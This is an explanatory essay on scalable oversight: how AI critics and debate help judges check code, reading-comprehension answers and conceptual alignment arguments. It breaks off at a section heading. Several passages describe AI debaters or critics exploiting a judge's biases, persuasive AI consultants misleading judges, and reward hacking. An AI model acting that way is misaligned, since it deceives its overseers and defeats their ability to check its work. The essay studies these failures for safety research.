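# Whether critique and debate results on code transfer to conceptual alignment research

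## The question and why an answer key matters

Critique and debate are two ways of using AI systems to check other AI systems' work. A critique is a text that points out a flaw in a piece of work, and the person or model that writes it is the critic. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI work they could not reliably check unaided.

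Experiments have shown that AI-written critiques help people find bugs in code, and that debate can help a weaker judge answer factual questions. The researchers knew the right answers beforehand, so they could count how often the judge or critic got them. Much AI safety research consists of arguments for which nobody has the right answers. It is an open question whether the results carry over to such arguments.

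### Why people may need help

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The main reason to hand it to AI systems, according to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that learning to safely build a system far more capable than humans may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. AI systems already do some of this work. Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 the AI company Anthropic's model Claude came to write almost all the code for the company's alignment research and read most of the transcripts that researchers check for bad behaviour.

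Such work can mislead people even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that training on human approval favours research that looks right to human reviewers. The errors that remain are then disproportionately the ones reviewers miss. Carlsmith observes that if a mistake spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, the training run fails and the team tries again, but a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe may not allow a second try.

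Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is supposed to help because a judge who could not find a flaw alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, express the hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game (a state in which neither debater would gain by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Critique relies on much the same assumption, that recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. The assumption can fail if debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases and prior beliefs, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discuss as "judge hacking".

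Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge questions it and then decides whether to believe it. Kenton and colleagues assigned their consultant the correct answer in half the runs and an incorrect one in the rest, to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback, where the human cannot tell the two apart. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where a person hears one model's case for an answer and must accept or reject it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat, because half the time the judge's only adviser is arguing for a falsehood. They therefore also measured a judge who answers without help, which is a harder baseline to beat.

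### Answer keys, crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

All of these comparisons need an answer key, also called ground truth, which is a set of correct answers known independently of the judge. Researchers score judgements against it. Kenton and colleagues took theirs from existing multiple-choice tests. They kept the correct answer to each question and one incorrect answer picked at random, then counted how often the judge chose correctly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) used bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code and counted how many a critic caught.

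Some tasks lend themselves to this better than others. Bowkis and colleagues, following a distinction of Leike's from 2024, place research tasks on a spectrum:

- A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an attempt meets them. Proving a theorem is one example, and writing the code for an experiment is another.
- A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task.
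- A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

The last category does not include every fuzzy task. Recognising a picture of a bus is fuzzy because it is hard to write down what makes it a picture of a bus, yet people are very good at it and can easily supervise a machine that does it. The same paper takes its example of human judgement going wrong from the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's theory of special relativity forced them to give it up. The paper argues that the correction of a similar error about alignment could come too late, after the release of a dangerous system.

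People would most like help with fuzzy tasks, but these are hard to study experimentally. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists fuzzy tasks without automatic evaluation signals as a direction for future work and describes them as the tasks where scalable oversight is most valuable.

### Conceptual questions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as conceptual if people have no realistically accessible answer key for it and no widely accepted method of resolving it, but can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Examples include whether humans have free will and whether utilitarianism is the best theory of ethics.

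A question can be unanswered without being conceptual. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true, but mathematicians agree on what would settle it. Many practical questions are only partly conceptual. For example, logic can determine whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself, but choosing the requirements is a conceptual matter. The paper's dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), consists of expert-rated critiques of conceptual arguments. It is based on the idea that people disagree less when judging arguments than when judging conclusions.

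Carlsmith applies a similar idea to research. He calls research conceptual when people cannot evaluate it mainly through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and have to rely on thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

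Conceptual alignment research is alignment research that people must judge by argument because neither experiment nor formal proof can check it. Carlsmith's examples include identifying ways a future system could become dangerous, criticising safety methods that nobody can test yet, and clarifying what it means for a system to be an agent. Some early arguments about deceptive AI have become testable by experiment as models have improved, so which work counts as conceptual changes over time. The classification depends on whether a test exists when someone has to decide.

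### Two flawed pieces of work

Two invented cases, offered only as illustrations, show what the missing key does to measurement.

A programmer asks an AI system for a function that adds up the first *n* numbers in a list. The function it writes stops at number *n* − 1, a mistake known as an off-by-one bug. For the list 2, 5, 9 with *n* = 3, it returns 7 instead of 16. One critic writes that the loop stops a step too early, and another writes that the function crashes when *n* is zero. Anyone can check both claims by running the function. The first critic is right because the function returns 7, and the second is wrong because it correctly returns 0 when *n* is zero.

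Now suppose researchers have 100 such functions, each with one planted bug. If a critic correctly describes 70 of the bugs, its catch rate is 70 per cent. If it also makes 30 complaints that tests refute, then 30 of its 100 complaints are false alarms. To score a judge, the researchers present one sound and one unsound critique of each function, and if the judge picks the sound one 80 times, the judge's accuracy is 80 per cent. They can also mix in some functions that work, ask the judge which functions are faulty, and do this once with critiques and once without. The value of the help is the difference:

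gain = accuracy with help − accuracy without help

Every one of these numbers comes from setting a verdict beside a fact that a test has established.

The other case is an argument that training will favour honest AI systems, because training tends to find simple solutions and honesty is simpler than deception. On this view, an honest system only has to report what it takes to be true, while a deceptive one has to keep track of both the truth and a false story. A critic replies that simplicity depends on how the system represents things. If a system has a compact representation of what its human evaluators will approve of, and a much larger one of what is true, then telling the evaluators what they like to hear may be the simpler policy.

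A defender of the argument could reply that any capable system needs a good representation of the truth to function, so reporting it honestly takes little extra work. The critic could answer that a system trained on approval also needs a good representation of its evaluators. One expert might find the critique decisive, another might think it weakens the argument slightly, and a third might say the original claim already allowed for it. A bug in code can be demonstrated with an input for which the program returns 7 when it should return 16, but there is no such test for the argument. Experiments on existing models can inform the debate, but the claim also covers systems that nobody has built, and people could disagree about how far the findings apply to those systems.

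The scores from the code example therefore have no counterpart for the honesty argument. A catch rate requires a list of the real flaws, and a judge's accuracy requires knowing which critiques are sound. Researchers can use expert opinion instead of an answer key, but then they are measuring agreement, which constrains accuracy only loosely. Suppose a judge marks critiques as sound or unsound and agrees with an expert on a share *a* of them, and the expert is right on a share *q*. The judge's accuracy can lie anywhere between |*a* + *q* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *q*|. With 90 per cent agreement and an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time, the judge is right on 85 to 95 per cent of the critiques. If the expert is right only 60 per cent of the time, the judge is right on 50 to 70 per cent. Researchers can measure *q* when they have an answer key, but nobody knows it for the honesty argument.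 These bounds also rest on the generous assumption that each critique is simply sound or unsound.

Preferences have the same weakness. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors which critiques they preferred overall, which requires no answer key and would be just as easy to do for philosophy. On code, they could compare those preferences with how often critics caught the inserted bugs.

To partly make up for the missing answer key, Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes in conceptual arguments, as experimenters plant bugs in programs. The resulting key covers only mistakes that the person planting them already knew to be mistakes, so it leaves out the objections that divide experts.

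### What "transfer" could mean

Someone who asks whether the results on code and factual questions transfer to conceptual work could be asking any of three things.

The question could be whether a critic trained on code still finds real flaws in conceptual arguments. Tests corrected the critic as it learned to find bugs. On a conceptual argument, it might still find real weaknesses, or it might produce objections that only sound good.

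The question may be whether a judge can still tell good critiques from bad ones when the subject is conceptual research instead of code. A programmer who doubts a critique can run the code, but a reader who doubts a conceptual point, such as one about simplicity, can only think harder about it or ask another reader.

Or they could be asking whether a judge with a critic still does better than a judge without one, which is what someone deciding whether to use the method at all needs to know. A critic might raise the point about representation along with four fluent but wrong objections, and a judge who cannot tell which objections are right could end up further from the truth than one who had read only the argument. Even a judge who is excellent at evaluating critiques gains nothing from a critic that raises only what the judge would have noticed anyway.

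These three can also differ in the experiments. A catch rate measures how often the critic finds flaws, but not whether anyone would believe it. Comparing judges with and without a debate measures the combined effect and may not show which part produced it. The later cases therefore need to be assessed on all three, because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Two kinds of disadvantage

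It also matters why the judge needed help. An information gap is the disadvantage a judge has when the debaters have seen material that the judge has not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes a set-up in which the judge may be the same model as the debaters but cannot read the text that the question is about. The debaters therefore help partly by supplying the missing text, one quotation at a time.

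An ability gap exists when a judge is less capable than the debaters but sees the same material. Kenton and colleagues created one by having weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics and science questions that every participant could read in full. A reader of the honesty argument is in the same position as those judges and can read the whole argument.

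## Trained critics that find bugs in code

OpenAI trained critics for summaries before it trained them for code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used human-written examples to train language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, the task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the setting is a video game, since the king is Steve from *Minecraft*.

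### Flaws in summaries

The researchers asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Reviewers with this help listed about 50 per cent more flaws. They found something to criticise in 78 per cent of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54 per cent for reviewers working alone.

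Reviewers could have produced longer lists just by accepting bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries with a hidden flaw and describe the flaw separately. Reviewers with help found the flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for reviewers working alone. The people who had hidden the flaws also judged whether the reviewers' critiques were valid. They accepted 71 per cent of critiques from reviewers with help and 73 per cent from those working alone, so the help added critiques while barely lowering the share that were valid.

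Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model can say everything it can detect. They compared three abilities: generating an answer, telling whether an answer is flawed, and saying what the flaw is. To put these on one scale, they had a model write two answers to the same question and measured the quality of

- one answer taken at random, which reflects the ability to generate;
- the better answer according to the model's own yes-or-no estimate of whether each has a flaw;
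- the better answer according to how severe a flaw the model's critique of each had pointed out, in a human's judgement.

If the yes-or-no estimate picks better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect some flaws that it does not put into words. The estimates did better on summaries and logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a careless author and guess that the summary is poor, so the gap need not mean that it is holding back a specific objection. In either case, a judge who relies on critiques learns only about the flaws that the critic can articulate.

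The first limitation the paper lists is the lack of ground truth. Reviewers comparing critiques agreed with each other about 75 per cent of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. This casts some doubt on the method's assumption that critiques are easier to judge than the work they criticise. The paper's suggestions for tasks to try next include coding, where the truth is more objective.

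### How contractors planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4-family model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was also used to train ChatGPT. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

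To make most of the training data, contractors took answers in which ChatGPT had written Python code, edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In the paper's example, a function should make a list of *n* separate empty lists, but the altered version puts the same empty list into the list *n* times. Both versions return what looks like *n* empty lists, but in the altered version, adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The researchers asked contractors to run an existing critic on their altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

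The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained trivial complaints or described a problem that did not exist. They also rated its overall quality, and the reward model learned to predict that rating. The planted bug therefore affected the critic's reward indirectly, through the overall rating of a contractor who knew exactly where the bug was.

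A simpler design would have had people rate critiques of unaltered answers. The researchers list several problems with this design. Style sways people's preferences, raters struggle to check obscure claims, and they can overlook a serious flaw that every critique missed. Many unaltered answers also have no severe flaw.

### What the critic caught

The team tested the critic on planted bugs kept out of its training and on natural mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier contractor had caught. The natural mistakes are more realistic but tend to be easier to find and less severe, since somebody had already spotted them. In both tests, the raters saw a description of the known bug. They did not know who or what had written each critique, and nobody rated their own.

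The human competitors came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they didn't know particular programming libraries well enough and some bugs were difficult. They add that one could surely find people who would beat the models.

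On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 per cent of the time. They preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT's help to those by people alone 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes this last result as people with help outperforming those without, but the experiment measured which of two critiques a second contractor preferred.

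People working with the critic started from its draft and edited it, often deleting its comments and seldom adding their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. Compared with the critic's own critiques, they were no more comprehensive but contained fewer invented bugs.

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques helped contractors judge code they could not run. They collected pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, with one solution in each pair passing the tests and the other failing. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to say which was correct. McAleese and colleagues report "broadly negative results", with no significant gain from the critiques. They suspect this is because they put more effort into the solutions than the critiques, sampling many solutions to find convincing wrong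 ones but only one critique of each. They also used an early version of the critic. Still, this is the paper's only direct measurement of a judge's accuracy with and without a critic, and the contractors, like readers of a conceptual argument, could not check their answers by running code.

### Bugs that do not exist

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to name the real bug and also more likely to invent one. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. In one of the paper's samples, a function that should open files only inside the folder "/safedir" checks that the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that someone could bypass the check with a folder named "/safedir2", which begins the same way. It also objected that the function opens files only for reading and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities", which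 the researchers consider an overstatement.

The team built a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control how many claims the critic makes. A critique consists of quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment. The method forces the model to start new quotations, samples 28 critiques of each answer, and keeps the one with the highest value of

score = reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

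In an invented example, one critique has two quoted passages and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five and a reward score of 0.4. If each quoted passage adds a length modifier of 0.1 to the score, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Changing the modifier can therefore make the same critic more cautious or more thorough without retraining. The standard setting produced about four quoted passages per critique.

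The researchers do not know which search setting is best, because they considered it too expensive to collect feedback and train a separate model at each one. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs. Teams of people and critics struck a better balance between finding real bugs and inventing false ones than the critic alone did at any search setting, again because people removed false claims.

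### Which parts need an answer key

In this design, the planted bug, its written description, and the agreement among raters that these two make possible all depend on knowing the right answer.

When the researchers trained critics only on critiques of unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. GPT-4 rated the critiques in this comparison because the results were too poor to be worth a human evaluation. The researchers favour the explanation that human raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, so the reward model learned from noisier ratings. If that is right, simply collecting people's opinions of critiques would have produced a weaker critic even on code.

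The paper reports its agreement rates only in charts. Contractors agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the critiques were of a poor real-world answer, but agreed significantly more when the bug was planted and came with a description.

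It may be possible to recreate part of this for conceptual work. If someone plants a bad step in an argument, as Carlsmith proposes, and describes it, raters would probably agree on whether a critique mentions that step. They would have more trouble judging the critique's other objections, which they cannot test. Planted flaws could therefore give a usable measure of how many flaws a conceptual critic catches, but would leave its false alarms largely unmeasured.

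Before the researchers added the search method, training on planted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A critic of arguments might likewise become good at finding the mistakes people think of planting, such as equivocation or a missing premise, and ignore unfamiliar ones.

### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT outside code. They had it critique a large sample of answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to programming, that one human rater had called flawless. Whenever CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second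 rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

The paper's abstract says the critic successfully identified hundreds of errors. Contractors confirmed these errors just after reading the critic's argument for them. Nobody had planted the flaws, so the contractors had no reference description to compare the critiques with.

The difference between 24 and 6 per cent has several possible explanations. The critic may have found mistakes that the first rater missed. It may have picked out answers that a second rater would have marked down even without a critique, which is useful but different from explaining a flaw. Or it may have led some contractors to see a problem that was not there. If the critic flags 100 answers that are no worse than average, about six would get a low rating on a second look anyway. The other 18 low ratings would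 be some mixture of real errors and persuasion, and the experiment does not show the proportions.

The contractors declined to lower the rating substantially in about three-quarters of the cases, so they were not simply deferring to the critic. Saunders and colleagues' check with hidden flaws is also reassuring, though their reviewers could compare each summary with the original passage. Settling the matter for general answers would require giving contractors convincing but false critiques of good answers and counting how often they lowered the rating.

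This is good evidence that a critic trained mostly on code can draw attention to problems in other tasks, but weaker evidence about conceptual arguments. The paper reports a single figure for all the tasks together, so a wrong date and a weak philosophical argument would count equally, and it does not report how many of the answers were arguments.

### Code review since CriticGPT

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex models and now uses routinely. Unlike CriticGPT, which the post says was not suitable for practical deployment, the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. When the team gave a GPT-5 model these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed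 code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7 per cent of its comments, although some of those comments may not have described real bugs.

The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

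A critic can be right most of the time and still not be worth reading if its claims take too long to check. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an 80 per cent chance of being correct then saves an average of 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. If checking took 50 minutes, the same comment would lose an average of 4 minutes (48 − 50 − 2 = −4). Conceptual claims often take far longer than 50 minutes to check.

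AI reviewers do worse in independent tests than OpenAI's deployment figures suggest. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers 174 real code changes, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects, using GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, which are no longer OpenAI's strongest models. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1 per cent, even though AI judges rated 78 per cent of its comments as useful. Judged by those ratings alone, it would have looked like a good critic. Experts can disagree considerably about critiques of code as well. When three expert developers classified 60 of the review comments, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

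Newer models still face a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0 per cent of wrong items when acting as a reviewer and rejected 7.8 per cent of correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4 per cent of the wrong items but rejected 58.4 per cent of the correct ones. Youden's *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0 for a reviewer no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Opus 5.5 scores 0.15 and Astra 0.01, so Astra caught more errors mainly by rejecting more items, whether right or wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that Claude 5.5 models named the defect in a larger share of plausible but wrong patches when they used more reasoning effort.

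Even on code, the list of known bugs used to grade a model can be badly incomplete. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed over 18 months, then asked ten models to find bugs in the code as it stood at the start of that period. No model found more than 20.8 per cent of the listed bugs, and no more than 8.1 per cent of any model's reports matched one. A panel of AI judges examined a sample of the unmatched reports and confirmed 84 per cent as real bugs, which suggests that most were not false alarms. In one check of the panel, the researchers graded 180 reports without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 93 per cent of those that neither side had found inconclusive.

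The models had mostly found real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. Paina and colleagues could tell because they had instructed the judges to trigger each reported bug with realistic input. There is no such test for an objection to a conceptual argument, so if a critic raises one that is missing from the experts' list, the experts have to argue about whether it is valid.

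## Debate about a text the judge cannot read

To test debate, researchers needed questions with known answers that the judge could not work out alone. Several teams used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People with time to read the story usually answer correctly, but people who have not read it can do little more than guess. Letting only the debaters read the story creates an information gap. The experiments cut each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

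### Short debates that did not help

The first attempts gave the judge some access to the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters and to support each argument with up to three excerpts. The judges, 194 online crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the full story. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also saw the excerpts for both answers, and on the rest they saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Judges were most accurate when they saw the excerpts without the arguments.

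Writers in that experiment could not reply to one another, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Its 16 judges, the better half of 32 recruits, had five minutes for each judgement. They chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and excerpts, 72.8 per cent when they also had the arguments, and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. The remaining answers include some abstentions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

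Both experiments were hard tests of debate because the judges in the comparison condition also had the story and the best excerpts. The experiments measured what arguments add for someone who already has the evidence.

### Hiding the story completely

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the debaters could read the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate, which they did after 2.7 rounds on average.

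The researchers ranked judges by a score that rewarded accurate confidence and charged for each extra round:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who immediately answers "50 per cent" scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 with human consultants. Judges with human consultants therefore did worse, on average, than if they had immediately answered "50 per cent".

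In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so that the judge read equally long transcripts. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Some could question the debaters, but this did not affect their accuracy. The researchers also measured how well judges did with no help.

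| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The "about 50%" figure reflects the judges' opinions before the debate, which were nearly always close to even. The two 10-point gains over consultancy among human judges are the main evidence for debate on this task. The 2023 gain is less certain (*p* = 0.04), partly because the team added consultancy and AI debaters months after it began collecting debates, and the set of debaters changed over that time.

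In 2023, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60 per cent of the time.

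### How a quotation helps the judge

One question in the two-turn experiment asks what the main concern is of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. Suppose two debaters argue about this in front of a judge who has never seen the story.

1. The debater for the wrong answer quotes the ship's machine, which tells the passengers that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. The judge can be sure that the line is in the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program compared each quotation with the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked only exact matches as verified.
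2. The debater claims that these masters must be bounty hunters, who would want their captives in good condition. The quotation is genuine, but the claim goes beyond it.
3. The opponent has read the same story and quotes another line, in which the machine explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The judge now has two genuine lines and can see which answer fits both.
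4. The opponent adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but a single quotation could disprove it. If the first debater does not produce one, the judge has a reason to believe the opponent.

A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can stop after the second step. If the judge asks for contrary evidence and none appears, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. This was the most common cause of mistakes in consultancy, contributing to 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study and 52 per cent in Michael and colleagues'.

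The first step has strong experimental support. A GPT-4 Turbo judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from the debates, and more accurate when they kept the quotations and removed the arguments. Any free text seems to have given the debater on the wrong side a chance to mislead the judge. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on the quotations.

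There is less evidence that judges benefit from debaters answering each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares debate with three forms of consultancy. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained for the task. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time when it heard one consultant, 72 per cent when its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, were averaged, and 75 per cent when it saw both cases side by side. In a real debate, where each side could respond to the other, it was right 77 per cent of the time. Seven of the nine percentage points gained therefore came from seeing the case for both answers, and at most two from rebuttal. The judge was also just as accurate in debates with a single turn,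 where rebuttal was impossible, as in debates with two.

Rebuttal may matter more with better debaters. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges rated GPT-4 much worse than people at engaging with an opponent's points. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, but judges did worse with consultancies, so the amount of quotation cannot fully explain debate's advantage. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it but did not.

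Khan and colleagues also ran debates with nothing hidden from the judge, on existing tests of knowledge and reasoning. On nine of ten tests, a GPT-4 judge did worse after reading a debate between copies of GPT-4 than GPT-4 did by answering directly. Claude 2, a weaker model, also gained nothing from judging GPT-4 debaters. These models are now several generations old, and the researchers thought weak judgement might have been the obstacle. Still, with much the same debate format, the team saw large gains when the judge lacked the text and none when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

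### More persuasive debaters

Making a debater more persuasive might help judges find the truth, or it might only help the debater win. To find out which, Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them. For each turn, they sampled several arguments, often 16, and kept the one that another model, which had not read the story, rated most likely to persuade a judge. In some versions, the debater also revised its argument after a critique.

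They entered 20 debaters of varying strength in a tournament and gave each an Elo rating, the system that chess uses. A debater received one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Call the first minus the second *D*. When two copies of the same debater face each other, the Elo formula predicts that the judge will be right with probability

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

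The judge is right half the time when *D* = 0 and 76 per cent of the time when *D* = 200. If extra persuasiveness raises both ratings equally, *D* stays the same and so does the judge's accuracy. In the tournament, *D* grew as debaters became more persuasive, and judges of the stronger debaters were more accurate. Judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

This result is attractive because counting wins doesn't require an answer key. A developer could select or train debaters to win arguments about questions that nobody can answer, and hope that the judge's accuracy rises too. But the researchers needed an answer key to measure the rise in accuracy. On a question without one, *D* is unknown and could be negative.

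The task may also have made *D* favourable. The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, and a debater defending the correct answer has better ones to choose from. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is correct. Their models had also been trained to be honest, and often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. The researchers chose QuALITY partly because the models conceded less often on it than on other tests. A model without this reluctance might gain more from practice in arguing for falsehoods.

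Arnesen and colleagues later trained debaters to win, without using an answer key in the training. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge did not improve it. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words as before, and the trained consultants seem to have quoted less and repeated themselves more. So after training, winning was still linked to being right, but again in a game where good quotations win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which extends debate training to mathematics, warns that without constraints on the players, the critic can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of finding real mistakes.

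### Debate without the hidden text

A recent experiment suggests that people can benefit from debate even without verified quotations. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, one arguing for a true statement about one of these developments and the other for a false one. The human experiments had 507 participants in total, each of whom judged one debate or consultancy. By design, about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

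Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. Consultancy did not help (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). On a different question about the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent after a debate. The paper describes this as a benefit that carries over, but the change was not statistically significant.

A hidden document is therefore not strictly necessary. The judges still faced something like an information gap, though, because the debaters had facts about these technologies that the judges lacked, and could change a judge's mind by mentioning one. The judges' accuracy was also far below the 88 per cent that Khan and colleagues' judges reached with verified quotations, although the questions and the judges' starting points were too different for a direct comparison. AI judges, which already have more of the facts, had mixed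 results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop might be due to chance.

### When the judge has read the whole argument

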